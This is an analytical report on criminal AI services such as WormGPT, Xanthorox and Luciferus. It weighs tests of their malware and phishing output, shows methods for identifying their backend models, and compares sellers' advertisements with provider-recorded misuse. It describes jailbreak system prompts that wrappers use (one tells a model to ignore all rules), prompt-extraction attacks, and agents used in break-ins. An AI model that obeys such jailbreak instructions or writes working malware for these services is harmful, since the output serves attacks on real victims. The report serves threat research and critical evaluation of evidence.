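People caught the tools' phishing emails more often than the older, ordinary ones. They couldn't decide in about 15% of cases in each group, so they accepted roughly 7% of the tools' emails as genuine, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones. A criminal would care about the acceptance rate, which was about twice as high for the ordinary emails.

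The gap of nearly nine percentage points is fairly uncertain, however. If all the answers were independent, its margin of error would be almost eight points either way. But each person gave several answers and each group had only 30 different emails, so the real margin is probably wider. The 15-point gap for websites is more convincing.

About 77% of the tools' emails urgently demanded account details, money or something similar, compared with 30% of the ordinary emails, most of which tried to get the reader to reply, call a number or open a document. The tools may have done worse only because the sellers' sample requests were for a clumsy kind of fraud. A better fraudster could have asked the same tools for something subtler.

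The test conditions were artificial too. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably explains why they suspected so many genuine emails. They also couldn't see the sender's address or the web address, which often reveal a phishing attempt. The result casts doubt on claims that the tools of 2023 wrote unusually persuasive phishing emails, but it doesn't show that those emails were useless to someone sending them in bulk.

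### What WormGPT's sales show

The study's best-known number is WormGPT's revenue of $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. The team found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used, and looked up the payments in public records. It valued the 27 Bitcoin payments at $26,783 and the 57 Ethereum payments at $1,542. On these figures, the average Ethereum payment was $27, far below the listed price of €109 a month.

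The dollar amounts are almost certainly wrong. The payments came to 0.2414 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, so the study's figures imply these prices per coin:

$26,783 / 0.2414 = about $111,000 per bitcoin

$1,542 / 2.41 = about $640 per ether

Neither price is possible for that summer. Barchart (2023) gives $30,077 for a bitcoin and $1,849 for an ether on June 30, and Fortune (2023) reports that bitcoin stayed at around $30,000 until mid-August. Nahar (2023) reported in *Crypto Price Today* that a bitcoin cost about $26,600 and an ether just under $1,550 in mid-October. The October prices are very close to the two revenue figures. Most likely, someone recorded the price of one coin instead of the total value of the payments.

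At the actual prices, the total was about $10,000 to $12,000. The Ethereum payments averaged $65 to $80, still less than a month's subscription, and the Bitcoin payments averaged $230 to $270. Some customers may have had discounts or paid in instalments, or some payments may have been for something else. Others have repeated the larger figure, including *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which states that one service earned more than $28,000 in two months.

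Even $10,000 in payments shows only that people wanted WormGPT enough to pay for it. Payment records don't show whether the buyers received it or whether it worked. The payments continued until September 12, about a month after the developer announced the closure, and the researchers themselves paid a WormGPT shop that sent them nothing.

### Tests of newer services

Later tests covered much newer products but used far fewer requests. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?*, from September 2026, is about Luciferus, the uncensored service sold on Exploit. According to Markovic, Sophos asked it for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus returned an explanation in Russian, followed by source code. Sophos did not run or otherwise check the code.

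Sophos concluded that the answer supports the seller's claim that Luciferus will respond to direct requests for malware. That conclusion is fair, because one answer is enough to show that the service doesn't always refuse. But one answer leaves open whether the code worked, whether the next request would have succeeded, and whether a free model would have done the same. Sophos also couldn't verify the seller's claims about performance and privacy.

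The test used Junior, the cheapest plan, which costs $22 on the Luciferus website. The forum listing has different plans that start at $35. The cheapest plan, like a free trial, may run on a different model from the more expensive plans, so a careful tester records the plan as well as the date.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two services, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, in late 2025. WormGPT 4, another product with the old name, cost $50 a month or $220 for life. When the researchers asked for a script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, it supplied one along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT, a free tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, took them less than five minutes to set up on most Linux systems. It wrote a phishing email, a ransom note, a script for moving from one computer to another inside a network, and a script for stealing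 saved emails.

Unit 42 repeatedly calls the scripts "functional" but doesn't report that anyone ran them. The chatbot's reply described the WormGPT 4 script as "fully functional", but that isn't evidence that it works. The researchers may well be right, since the tasks were simple and experienced analysts can often tell whether a short script would work by reading it. But readers can't tell from the article whether "functional" is that kind of expert judgement or a test result. The article also doesn't mention repeated attempts or a comparison with another model.

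Some of the results are less impressive in detail. KawaiiGPT's script for moving through a network works only if the attacker can already log in as a legitimate user. Its phishing email urgently asks the reader to verify a bank account, and the Indiana participants said such urgent requests made them suspicious. Unit 42 describes the code as rudimentary and says the network script offers nothing very new.

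Yet the article concludes that the analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs". Asking a tool for a script can't confirm that. The article's other evidence is a WormGPT 4 Telegram channel with 571 subscribers and the KawaiiGPT developer's claim of more than 500 registered users. Those numbers suggest interest in the tools, but they don't show that anyone used them in an attack.

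Other hands-on reports have similar gaps or address different questions. Underhill reports that the output of DIG AI was "sufficient for conducting malicious activities in practice". That verdict is hard to use without knowing which tasks the testers set and how often the output worked. According to SecureWorld, ThreatDown's examination of Kriminal focused mainly on which model was behind the service. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox's code and studied how the tool was built.

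### What a sound test needs

In a better test, the testers write down the tasks and what counts as success before they open the tool, and they give every tool the same tasks. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep rewording a request until they get a striking result, then publish that. Requests from the seller's screenshots are useful for checking the seller's claims, but the list should also include tasks the seller didn't choose.

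Each task then needs repeated trials, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If a tool writes a working program 30% of the time, a tester who tries once will usually see a failure and call the tool a fake, but has a 30% chance of seeing a success and calling it dangerous. With six successes in 20 independent tries, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. To distinguish reliably between a tool that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time, a tester needs about 150 answers from each. Spreading those answers over many tasks is better than asking one question 150 times.

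The average success rate may also understate what a patient user can get. If a tool succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

But this only helps users who can tell which of the five programs works. A beginner may have to try all five on a victim. So researchers should report success rates for both single answers and several attempts, and state who chose among the programs.

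The testers also have to run the output, and do so in isolation. They run malware on a disposable computer that is filled with dummy files and has no connection to other people's systems, and check whether it does what they asked. They run an exploit against a private copy of the vulnerable software, as in the VICIdial test. A second copy with the flaw repaired is a useful control, because a program that has the same effect on both copies isn't exploiting that flaw. Testers who fix errors in the code before running it should report the fixes, since a customer without their skills couldn't have used the code.

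Emails can't be tested by running them, so people have to judge them, and the judges shouldn't know who or what wrote each one. The comparison emails should attempt the same kind of fraud. Doing this would have removed the main ambiguity in the Indiana result.

A comparison with a free model is just as important, and the newer tests by Sophos and Unit 42 had none. The Indiana researchers did run their quality measures directly on some uncensored models. Pygmalion-13B, which anyone could download, produced code that compiled and went undetected 47% of the time. That was better than five of the nine services, including BadGPT at $120 a month and XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month and scored 5%. XXXGPT's customers therefore paid for a much worse result on this measure than they could have had for free. However, Pygmalion-13B produced no valid phishing websites, and none of its emails got past the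 spam filter.

Free uncensored models are easy to find. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. One model responded successfully to about 93% of harmful test requests, so a paid service does not show unusual capability by answering such a request. The team also found experienced forum users explaining to newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

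The free model has to be current, because a 2026 service will easily beat a free model from 2023. Including a leading commercial model would also be sensible, since ReliaQuest found that forum users also consider these and now discuss models made for crime less often.

Finally, other people should be able to check the results. Lin and colleagues at Indiana released their requests, the tools' answers, and programs for recalculating the quality scores. They warn that the scores may shift slightly because the outside tools can give different results at different times. Their list of results for others to reproduce leaves out the exploit and phishing tests, which show the most about what the tools could do. Publishing working malware would be irresponsible, but testers can share it privately with other researchers and publish the success rates.

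A small test of this kind could give Luciferus 20 tasks, with five tries each, run on an isolated machine, and send the same 100 requests to a free version of Qwen. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that a model from the Qwen family is behind Luciferus. If both produced working programs 60% of the time, Luciferus would do what its listing promises but give customers nothing they couldn't get for free. If Luciferus succeeded 60% of the time and Qwen 20%, the seller would have added something worth investigating.

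## Finding the model behind the product and what the product adds

Sophos suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on a Qwen model, and the seller's customers presumably know even less. The backend model largely determines how capable a service is, and an analyst who knows it can choose a free tool that makes a fair comparison. Investigators can identify the model in several ways, some much more reliable than others.

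### How investigators identify a backend model

The most direct evidence is source code, because a program that sends requests to a model has to contain the model's name or address. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so Lin and colleagues could read which OpenAI models the two products used. Source code also shows whether an advertised feature exists.

If the service is a website, investigators can record the traffic between the site and their browser. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the label "gpt-3.5-turbo", the name of an OpenAI model. But the browser exchanges data only with the seller's server, which may pass the request to some other model. ThreatDown read code on Kriminal's website that listed Grok as the main engine, and this evidence has the same limitation. In either case, the operator could change models and leave the old label in place.

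Most wrappers put hidden instructions in front of the customer's request, and investigators can often get the model to repeat them. Lin and colleagues tried this on 143 free chatbots whose instructions were visible, so they could check the results. They succeeded 93% of the time, and the recovered text was close to the original. They then recovered the instructions of 54 of 55 chatbots that hid them. Such instructions rarely name the backend, but they may contain a jailbreak, which suggests that the underlying model would otherwise refuse. Because a model can make up instructions, investigators ask several times and compare the answers.

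The provider of a commercial model can search its own logs for the service's accounts. Finding them is probably the best evidence that the service is a wrapper, although outsiders can't check the logs and each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models.

Investigators can also ask the service which model it is. The answer is weak evidence, since models often misidentify themselves and an operator can tell a model to give any name. The style of the service's answers is harder to fake. Models differ in their typical wording, layout and code comments, and software can be trained to tell them apart.

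The Indiana team used most of these methods:

| Service | Main evidence | Backend model |
|---|---|---|
| Evil-GPT | Source code | OpenAI Davinci-003 |
| WolfGPT | Source code | OpenAI Davinci-002 |
| BadGPT | Network traffic | OpenAI GPT-3.5 |
| XXXGPT | Page of the platform that hosted it | OpenAI GPT-3.5 |
| EscapeGPT | Label in network traffic, style of answers | OpenAI GPT-3.5 |
| DarkGPT | Its own chat page, style of answers | OpenAI Davinci-003 |
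| FreedomGPT | Download link in a related code repository, style of answers | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored |

The study lists the other two products it tested, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, as jailbreak prompts and names no backend for them.

### Recognising a model by its answers

For the last three services in the table, Lin and colleagues had clues but no proof. They trained a classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories, to recognise a model from its answers. It had six candidates, three from OpenAI (Davinci-002, Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5) and three open models (Pygmalion-13B, GPT-J and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored). The team sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code, six times at each of 21 "temperatures", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. That makes

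6 × 20 × 21 × 6 = 15,120

requests. Six failed, which left 15,114 responses. Other software converted the text and code in each response into numbers, and the classifier learned which patterns belonged to which model.

The team checked it by training on four-fifths of the responses, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until it had tested every response. Precision and recall were both 0.87, whereas random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Identifying the model behind a service can also draw on dozens of responses, so occasional mistakes matter less.

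The main weakness is that the classifier must choose one of the six models even when none of them is right. If a service ran on Claude, the classifier would name whichever candidate wrote most like Claude. Suppose that 30% of the answers it has to identify come from models outside the list. It would then be right about

0.7 × 0.87 = 61%

of the time, and collecting more answers from a service with an unlisted backend would only produce the same wrong verdict more often. The candidates also appear to have answered without any seller's instructions, so a service that tells its model to play a villain may not sound like the examples.

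The classifier's results for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT matched the earlier clues. Random guesses would match all three only once in 216 tries. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because related models write alike. If DarkGPT had falsely claimed to use Davinci-003 while running on another OpenAI model, the classifier might still have labeled it Davinci-003. But DarkGPT had stopped working by March 2024, two months after OpenAI retired Davinci-003, which supports the identification.

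A short list of candidate models was more reasonable in 2023 than it would be now, when thousands of altered open models are available and many descend from the same few originals. A current classifier would need a "none of these" option. Testers could leave a known model out of the training data and check whether the classifier assigns that model's answers to "none of these".

### Xanthorox

The developer of Xanthorox first announced it in October 2024 on a private Telegram channel and began advertising it on forums in February 2025. It was marketed as independent of other people's models, which WormGPT and Evil-GPT had relied on. Xanthorox supposedly ran custom-built models on its own servers, with no connection to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so customers' data would stay private. Besides the $300 monthly plan, the developer offered a $2,500 yearly package with custom training and round-the-clock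 support.

Sancho and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro asked Xanthorox for a program that runs hidden code on Windows and another that disguises JavaScript. They judged both to be effective and clearly explained. Xanthorox was much worse at finding information. The button for internet access produced an error message, and the model lacked information about fairly recent software flaws. The team found no sign of a separate store of documents that could have supplied it.

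Xanthorox output the same hidden instructions several times, sometimes without being asked. The instructions were to ignore all rules, behave as a flirtatious woman and use two tools. Sancho and colleagues wondered why anyone who owned and controlled a model would need to jailbreak it.

The team asked Xanthorox which model it was, and the reply was Google's Gemini Pro. Another reply gave a limit of 72,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, from which the team inferred that it was version 1.0. This evidence is shaky because it relies on the model's description of itself. But Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models and breaking its rules, though it did not confirm the version.

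In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox was "not a custom AI" and ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Its operator had joined these to open-source chat interfaces, a coding assistant and a kit that connects a model to security-testing programs. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service. Google's account fits the earlier suggestion by Sancho and colleagues that Xanthorox might have several backends.

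The seller's claims about independence and local hosting were false. The promise of privacy was also badly misleading, because customers' requests went to Google, the sort of company they were presumably paying to avoid. Xanthorox did write malicious code, as advertised, in the two tasks the team described. Sancho and colleagues call Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming" but also a useful tool for criminals, and both descriptions seem fair.

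They could not test Agentex, a version that supposedly turns a request into a finished malicious program on the customer's own computer. The evidence for it is still a demonstration video.

### WormGPT again, and an ordinary Mistral model

Cato Networks, a security company, examined two services that used the WormGPT name on BreachForums. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, a user called "keanu" posted the first on February 25, 2025, as a Telegram chatbot. It used xAI's Grok, with instructions meant to get around Grok's safeguards. The second, from "xzin0vich", ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

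The Decoder reports that Cato called this a "significant shift" in the misuse of language models. The original WormGPT already ran on another developer's model, GPT-J, so the important change was that newer backends are much more capable. The first of the two variants is also easier to stop, because xAI can close the accounts behind it, while a seller who has downloaded Mixtral can keep running it without Mistral's permission.

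In December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies said, based on a study with ITMO University, that sellers were offering ordinary language models as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. *ИИ в кибербезе*, a post by Positive Technologies on SecurityLab, says the company's analysts examined leaked source code from one such service and found an open Mistral model and cybersecurity articles from the internet. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid, so a seller who advertised the number of registered users would have overstated the number of paying customers about twentyfold.

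Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, adds that the hidden instructions told the model to pose as an AI without restrictions. The seller had advertised automatic port scanning (checking a computer for open network connections) and viruses that change their own code. Neither feature existed, and the service instead retold public material.

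This case weakens one of the arguments about Xanthorox. The operator used an open model but still added instructions about having no limits, so such instructions don't prove that a product relies on a commercial provider. They may be there for show, or because the open model refuses some requests. For Xanthorox, the decisive evidence was Google's confirmation.

Positive Technologies announced that "hacker AI" from the dark web turned out to be an ordinary open model, but the leaked code came from only one service. The wider conclusion is plausible because the Indiana study, Cato's examination and the Xanthorox case all support it. Ciancaglini and Sancho also found that KawaiiGPT, the free tool that Unit 42 tested, relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. None of these investigations found a model that a criminal seller had trained from scratch, but such a model might have been hard to recognise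 because most of the methods match a service to a known model.

### Calculating uplift

Even a complete identification of the backend leaves open whether customers gain anything by paying. The measure for that is uplift:

uplift = success rate with the product − success rate with the best free alternative

Both rates have to come from the same tasks and the same kind of user. Suppose a seller promises a chatbot that never refuses, works in four languages and keeps no records, and all of this is true. In a test, users complete 60% of their tasks with it. Similar users complete 55% with a free model. The uplift is

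60% − 55% = 5 percentage points

even though every claim in the listing is accurate. The free model may also never refuse and may know the same four languages, and keeping no records doesn't help anyone to finish a task.

It is easy to get a more impressive number by comparing the product with no AI at all. Suppose users without AI complete 20% of the tasks:

| Help available (invented figures) | Tasks completed | Gain over the row above |
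|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | |
| Best free model | 55% | 35 points |
| Paid product | 60% | 5 points |

AI adds 40 points in total, but 35 of them are available for free, so taking the product off the market would achieve little. Criminals gain much more from AI than the 5 points the product adds. Even if they bought nothing, they would complete nearly three times as many tasks as they could without AI.

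An uplift this small is hard to measure. With 100 independent attempts using each tool, the difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the product could easily be worse than the free model. A tester would need roughly 1,500 attempts with each tool to reliably detect a true difference of 5 points. For most purposes, a tester would only need to show that the uplift is not large, which takes far fewer attempts.

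The result also depends on the user. An experienced programmer who can install an open model might gain almost nothing from a paid service, while a beginner who can't install one may have only a mainstream chatbot that refuses, and could gain a lot from a product that works after login. Testing only experts will miss the value of convenience, and testing only beginners against a free alternative they don't know how to use will make the product look more advanced than it is.

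Some services add very little to the answers. Lin and colleagues found that Evil-GPT and WolfGPT sent requests to OpenAI's models without any added instructions. Someone with an ordinary OpenAI account could have gotten answers of the same quality by sending the same requests. Lin and colleagues also found that malicious content from public jailbreaks could be highly similar to what the paid services produced. Paid services compare even less favorably when KawaiiGPT is included, because the best free alternative may itself be a wrapper with a strong commercial backend.

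The fair comparison for products that promise to automate whole attacks is a free penetration-testing platform, not a bare chatbot. BI.ZONE found that most of the advanced offers on forums were based on open-source platforms of this kind, which are made for authorised testing of a system's defences. It also found that the products could produce a step-by-step plan, but that some steps might not work and the attack was likely to fail if the user couldn't interpret the results. A beginner might fail with both the product and the platform, in which case the product's uplift would be close to zero.

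Success rates don't measure some things that customers pay for. A wrapper may hide a customer's identity from the AI company, or save them from having to open an account under a false name. Sancho and colleagues think whether Xanthorox is worth its price depends on how much the customer values privacy. But the operator can still read everything, so the customer has to trust a criminal seller instead of an AI company.

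### "It is only a wrapper"

A wrapper inherits the ability of its backend, so discovering that a service is a wrapper doesn't prove that it is harmless. Xanthorox's developer falsely claimed to have trained its own model. If the claim had been true, customers would have been using a model from a small, unknown operation, which would almost certainly have been worse than Gemini. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox.

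The backends have also become much better since the Indiana tests. Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), a trade publication's account of the Positive Technologies study, reports that the best systems solve 93% to 100% of the tasks in Cybench and 91% to 97% of those in CyberGym, two popular tests of hacking ability. On cyber tasks, open-weight models reach the level of closed ones after 5 to 13 months. A seller who installs a leading open model in December 2026 could therefore offer roughly the capability that the best closed models had at some point between November 2025 and July 2026. The supply of open models is also growing. At the end of October, SecurityLab's *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (2026) reported that Mistral had released the weights of its model Large 4, with tighter limits on dangerous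 actions.

These figures show what sellers could use, but many will use something worse. A strong model costs more to run, so a seller who charges a fixed monthly fee makes more money with a cheap one. Positive Technologies found a service that did little more than retell public articles, although much better models were available at the time. So an analyst shouldn't assume that a service is as weak as those of 2023 or as strong as the best model on the market.

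The case for dismissing wrappers is stronger on reliability. A wrapper inherits its backend's refusals as well as its abilities, which is probably why XXXGPT did so much worse than EscapeGPT on the same OpenAI model. Its seller may also have to leave out features that would attract the provider's attention. Sancho and colleagues suggest this is why Xanthorox had no working internet access. Xanthorox's terms also banned customers from creating phishing sites and said they would lose their accounts if they did. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the internet button may just have been broken and the ban may have been meant as legal protection.

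Providers can also close the accounts a wrapper depends on, as Google did with Xanthorox. A ban may not last, because the operator can open new accounts, switch to another company's model or buy stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen keys to commercial models. A service with several backends, like Xanthorox, might lose one and continue with the others. But each change takes the operator time and money, and the jailbreak may not work on a new model.

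A provider can end a criminal service without meaning to, as OpenAI did when it retired the two models behind WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. Lin and colleagues class both models as uncensored, so the sellers probably had not needed a jailbreak to use them but would have needed one for OpenAI's newer models.

An open model protects a seller from most of these problems, though the seller then has to pay for computing power. This arrangement is also harder to investigate. Google could find Xanthorox in its own records, but if a seller runs Mixtral on a private server, Mistral has no record of what customers asked for.

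## Comparing advertisements with recorded misuse

Tests of what a criminal AI service can do don't show how criminals use AI. Most of the evidence of actual use comes from AI companies' account records and investigations of attacks, and less comes from police, victims and laboratory tests. All of this evidence has gaps, but they differ from the gaps in advertisements because the people providing it aren't trying to sell a criminal tool.

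### What AI providers can see

An AI provider can read what a user asked for and what the model answered, so it doesn't have to rely on a seller's claims or guess from a program's style whether AI wrote it.

But each provider sees only its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different models at different stages. Anthropic's records therefore can't show whether criminals prefer Claude to WormGPT.

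Providers also tend not to see how a model's output is used afterwards. Anthropic (2025) described a Russian-speaking developer who wrote malware with Claude's help. Samples appeared on VirusTotal from Russia, Britain and Ukraine within two hours of Claude producing the code. Anthropic saw this as a sign of possible attacks, but the developer or a partner may have uploaded the samples to check whether antivirus products would detect them.

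Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the most notable and novel cases the company had found, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic reports that it disrupted the activity in every case. A company has more reason to publish cases that make its models look powerful and its investigators effective than cases it noticed too late.

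Statistics from providers are more useful than selected cases, but they depend on whom the provider catches. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

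They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk people misuse Claude in each half-year. If Anthropic catches 20% of both groups, it bans 200 and 100 people, and 33% of them are higher-risk. If it then learns to catch half of the higher-risk group, it bans 200 and 250, and the share becomes

250 / 450 = 56%

although nobody has changed their behaviour. An improvement that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the published figures can't rule it out. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

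The breakdown of what people used Claude for is probably more reliable. Most of the recorded misuse was preparation, since people were developing tools, mostly malware, in 69% of the accounts. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, involved using Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network.

### What investigators, victims and laboratories can see

Incident responders, the specialists whom organisations hire after a break-in, can establish that an attack happened and what the attackers took. But they usually find the finished program and not the conversation that produced it, so they have to infer AI's role. Comments the AI wrote in the code can reveal its use, but an attacker can delete them, and one who leaves them in may still have been able to write the program unaided. Incident responders also work mainly for organisations that can afford them, so they see few frauds against individuals.

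Many companies that publish threat reports also sell security products. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the post that introduced its November 2026 threat report, promotes one of the company's own security products alongside the findings. The findings may still be correct, but this commercial interest is a good reason to ask for numbers that support a report's descriptions of a threat.

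Police can seize a suspect's devices and question the suspect, so a criminal case could link an AI tool to a victim's loss better than any other source. Little such evidence has reached the research literature. Hughes and colleagues found several studies based on interviews with police and other experts, and some surveys of the public. They note that this work depends on what defenders notice. One study compared cryptocurrency scam reports and abusive internet addresses before and after ChatGPT's release and found that both increased. Many other things changed over the same period, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

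Victims often can't tell that AI was involved. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people for video calls to reassure suspicious users. A customer who went to the police would probably have complained about a dishonest match, and the case would have been counted as an ordinary romance scam.

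Laboratory tests have the opposite problem, because the testers know that AI is involved but not whether any criminal would use it that way. Hughes and colleagues compare such tests to Rowhammer, a very complex attack that researchers can carry out but criminals largely ignore. Criminals may also find that old scripts that already work are cheaper than AI. Tests can also underestimate what criminals can do, because criminals may work on one target for months and can combine several tools.

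### Sorting the cases

Comparing advertisements with this other evidence gives four groups. "Confirmed" here means someone other than the seller has evidence of the misuse, such as account records, recovered code or a victim.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertised** | Ransomware that a seller built with Claude | APEX AI's complete attack plans |
| **No known advertisement** | Data theft by affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Whatever criminals do unnoticed |

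The cases were not chosen at random, so the sizes of the groups can't be used to estimate how often advertised tools turn out to be real. The comparison is useful for seeing which kinds of misuse the listings reveal and which they miss.

### Ransomware built with Claude

The best example of misuse that was both advertised and confirmed comes from Anthropic's August 2025 report. A seller based in Britain used Claude to build ransomware and had been active on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025, with the first offer dated January 17. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a program for hiding other Windows software from antivirus products cost $1,200. The seller posted video demonstrations and claimed that the products were only for education and research.

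Anthropic analysed the malware and called it capable. It could encrypt files on local and shared drives, delete Windows backup copies, and try to avoid security software in several ways. Anthropic also judged from the account's activity that the seller couldn't have built the encryption or evasion features without Claude. This is far better evidence than a listing, because the company could study both the seller's requests and the resulting code. But Anthropic doesn't describe running the ransomware against real security products, so its statement that such tools can get past them seems to be based on what the code contains.

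There is much less evidence of sales. Anthropic (2025) wrote in a public summary that the packages "were sold" to other cybercriminals. The full report documents the prices, forum posts and marketing, but doesn't give the number of buyers, the revenue or any victims. It is well established that someone offered capable ransomware built with AI, but it is unknown whether anyone bought it or used it to attack a company.

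Anthropic's account also doesn't mention the seller advertising any use of AI. Ransomware buyers had no particular reason to care who or what had written the product. A search for "GPT" or "Claude" would probably have missed these posts, and an analyst who read them would have seen an ordinary malware seller. Similarly, someone in the ShinyHunters group of cases used AI to work on an online shop for stolen card details, but customers couldn't see that AI was involved.

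So every count of AI listings misses some that result from AI misuse. The forum researchers saw sellers of trivial products boast of using AI, but this seller had a more serious product and apparently didn't mention AI. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that AI matters most in the listings that mention it.

Investigators can sometimes connect account records directly to underground posts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning accounts that were developing malware, including programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it had seen the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. Matching accounts to posts is probably the best way to check an underground claim, but only the provider can do it.

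### Advertised but unconfirmed

Most branded services belong in this group. Even for Xanthorox, Google's confirmation of the backend model doesn't show that any customer attacked anyone.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report lists advertised capabilities and recorded malware in separate tables. One table covers what sellers advertised, including fake images for passing identity checks. Another covers five pieces of malware with some connection to AI, of which three had appeared in real operations and two were experimental. One of the experimental programs, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus products wouldn't recognise it, but in its current form it couldn't break into anything.

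The company was less careful in the report's summary, where it wrote that the tools on offer were "lowering the barrier to entry for less sophisticated actors". Its evidence about these tools came from advertisements and forum discussions, which can show that sellers promise to help beginners but not that beginners are getting that help.

The label "unconfirmed" covers both claims nobody has checked and claims that turned out to be false. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group described in Anthropic's September report advertised cheap access to Claude. Customers' requests went to a different model, and the group used its software to steal their Anthropic logins, which it then sold. An analyst could correctly record the offer as fake and still miss the harm to customers.

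### A criminal exploit nobody advertised

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. This one let an attacker get around two-factor authentication (the extra code that many websites require after the password) in a popular browser-based tool for managing computers. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google doesn't mention any advertisement for the exploit.

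The company had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. It based this judgment on the exploit's code, which was full of textbook-style explanatory notes, had unusually tidy formatting, and included a severity rating that the model had apparently made up. The flaw was a logic error, a type of mistake that language models are good at spotting and traditional scanning software tends to miss.

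These clues are stronger evidence that AI helped write the program than that it helped find the flaw. If a skilled person had found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the code, the notes, the formatting and the invented rating could all look the same. Only the type of flaw, a logic mistake, suggests that AI found it, and people find such mistakes too.

There is good evidence of a serious plan to use the exploit, but no known victim. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Google says that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented its use, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered.

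### Break-ins with ordinary Claude

The most serious cases with victims in Anthropic's September report involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The attackers also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

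In another case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political organisations, media outlets and related companies, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites.

Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier. This opinion is informed, because the company can see how much of the work its model did, but there is no comparison group to test it against. Anthropic also reports that this activist and another attacker both used attack frameworks that anyone can download for free. How much Claude in particular helped them depends on what they could have done with those frameworks and an open model.

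None of these people seems to have needed a criminal AI service. They used the ordinary Claude, often with keys stolen from paying customers, which shows that serious misuse can happen without the product advertised in the listings. Other criminals may still have a use for such services, because Anthropic could hardly have found the ones who relied on something other than Claude.

The same kind of evidence exists for states. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A government has no reason to advertise its methods on a forum, so analysts who rely on listings would miss almost all state misuse.

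Until the providers published these reports, the public had neither an advertisement nor a confirmed case for any of this misuse. The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so some cases went unreported for up to nine months. In the summer of 2026, for example, there was no public evidence of the ShinyHunters cases. Some of the misuse that now has neither an advertisement nor a confirmed case will presumably be confirmed later, but there is no way to tell how much.

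### "Industrial-scale" or "don't panic"

Two very different assessments of AI and cybercrime came out a week apart in May 2026. On May 4, the University of Edinburgh quoted Ben Collier, one of the forum researchers, as saying that AI was not bringing cybercriminals real benefits as far as the team could tell. He said the team's message to industry was "don't panic yet." On May 11, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift to "the industrial-scale application of generative models".

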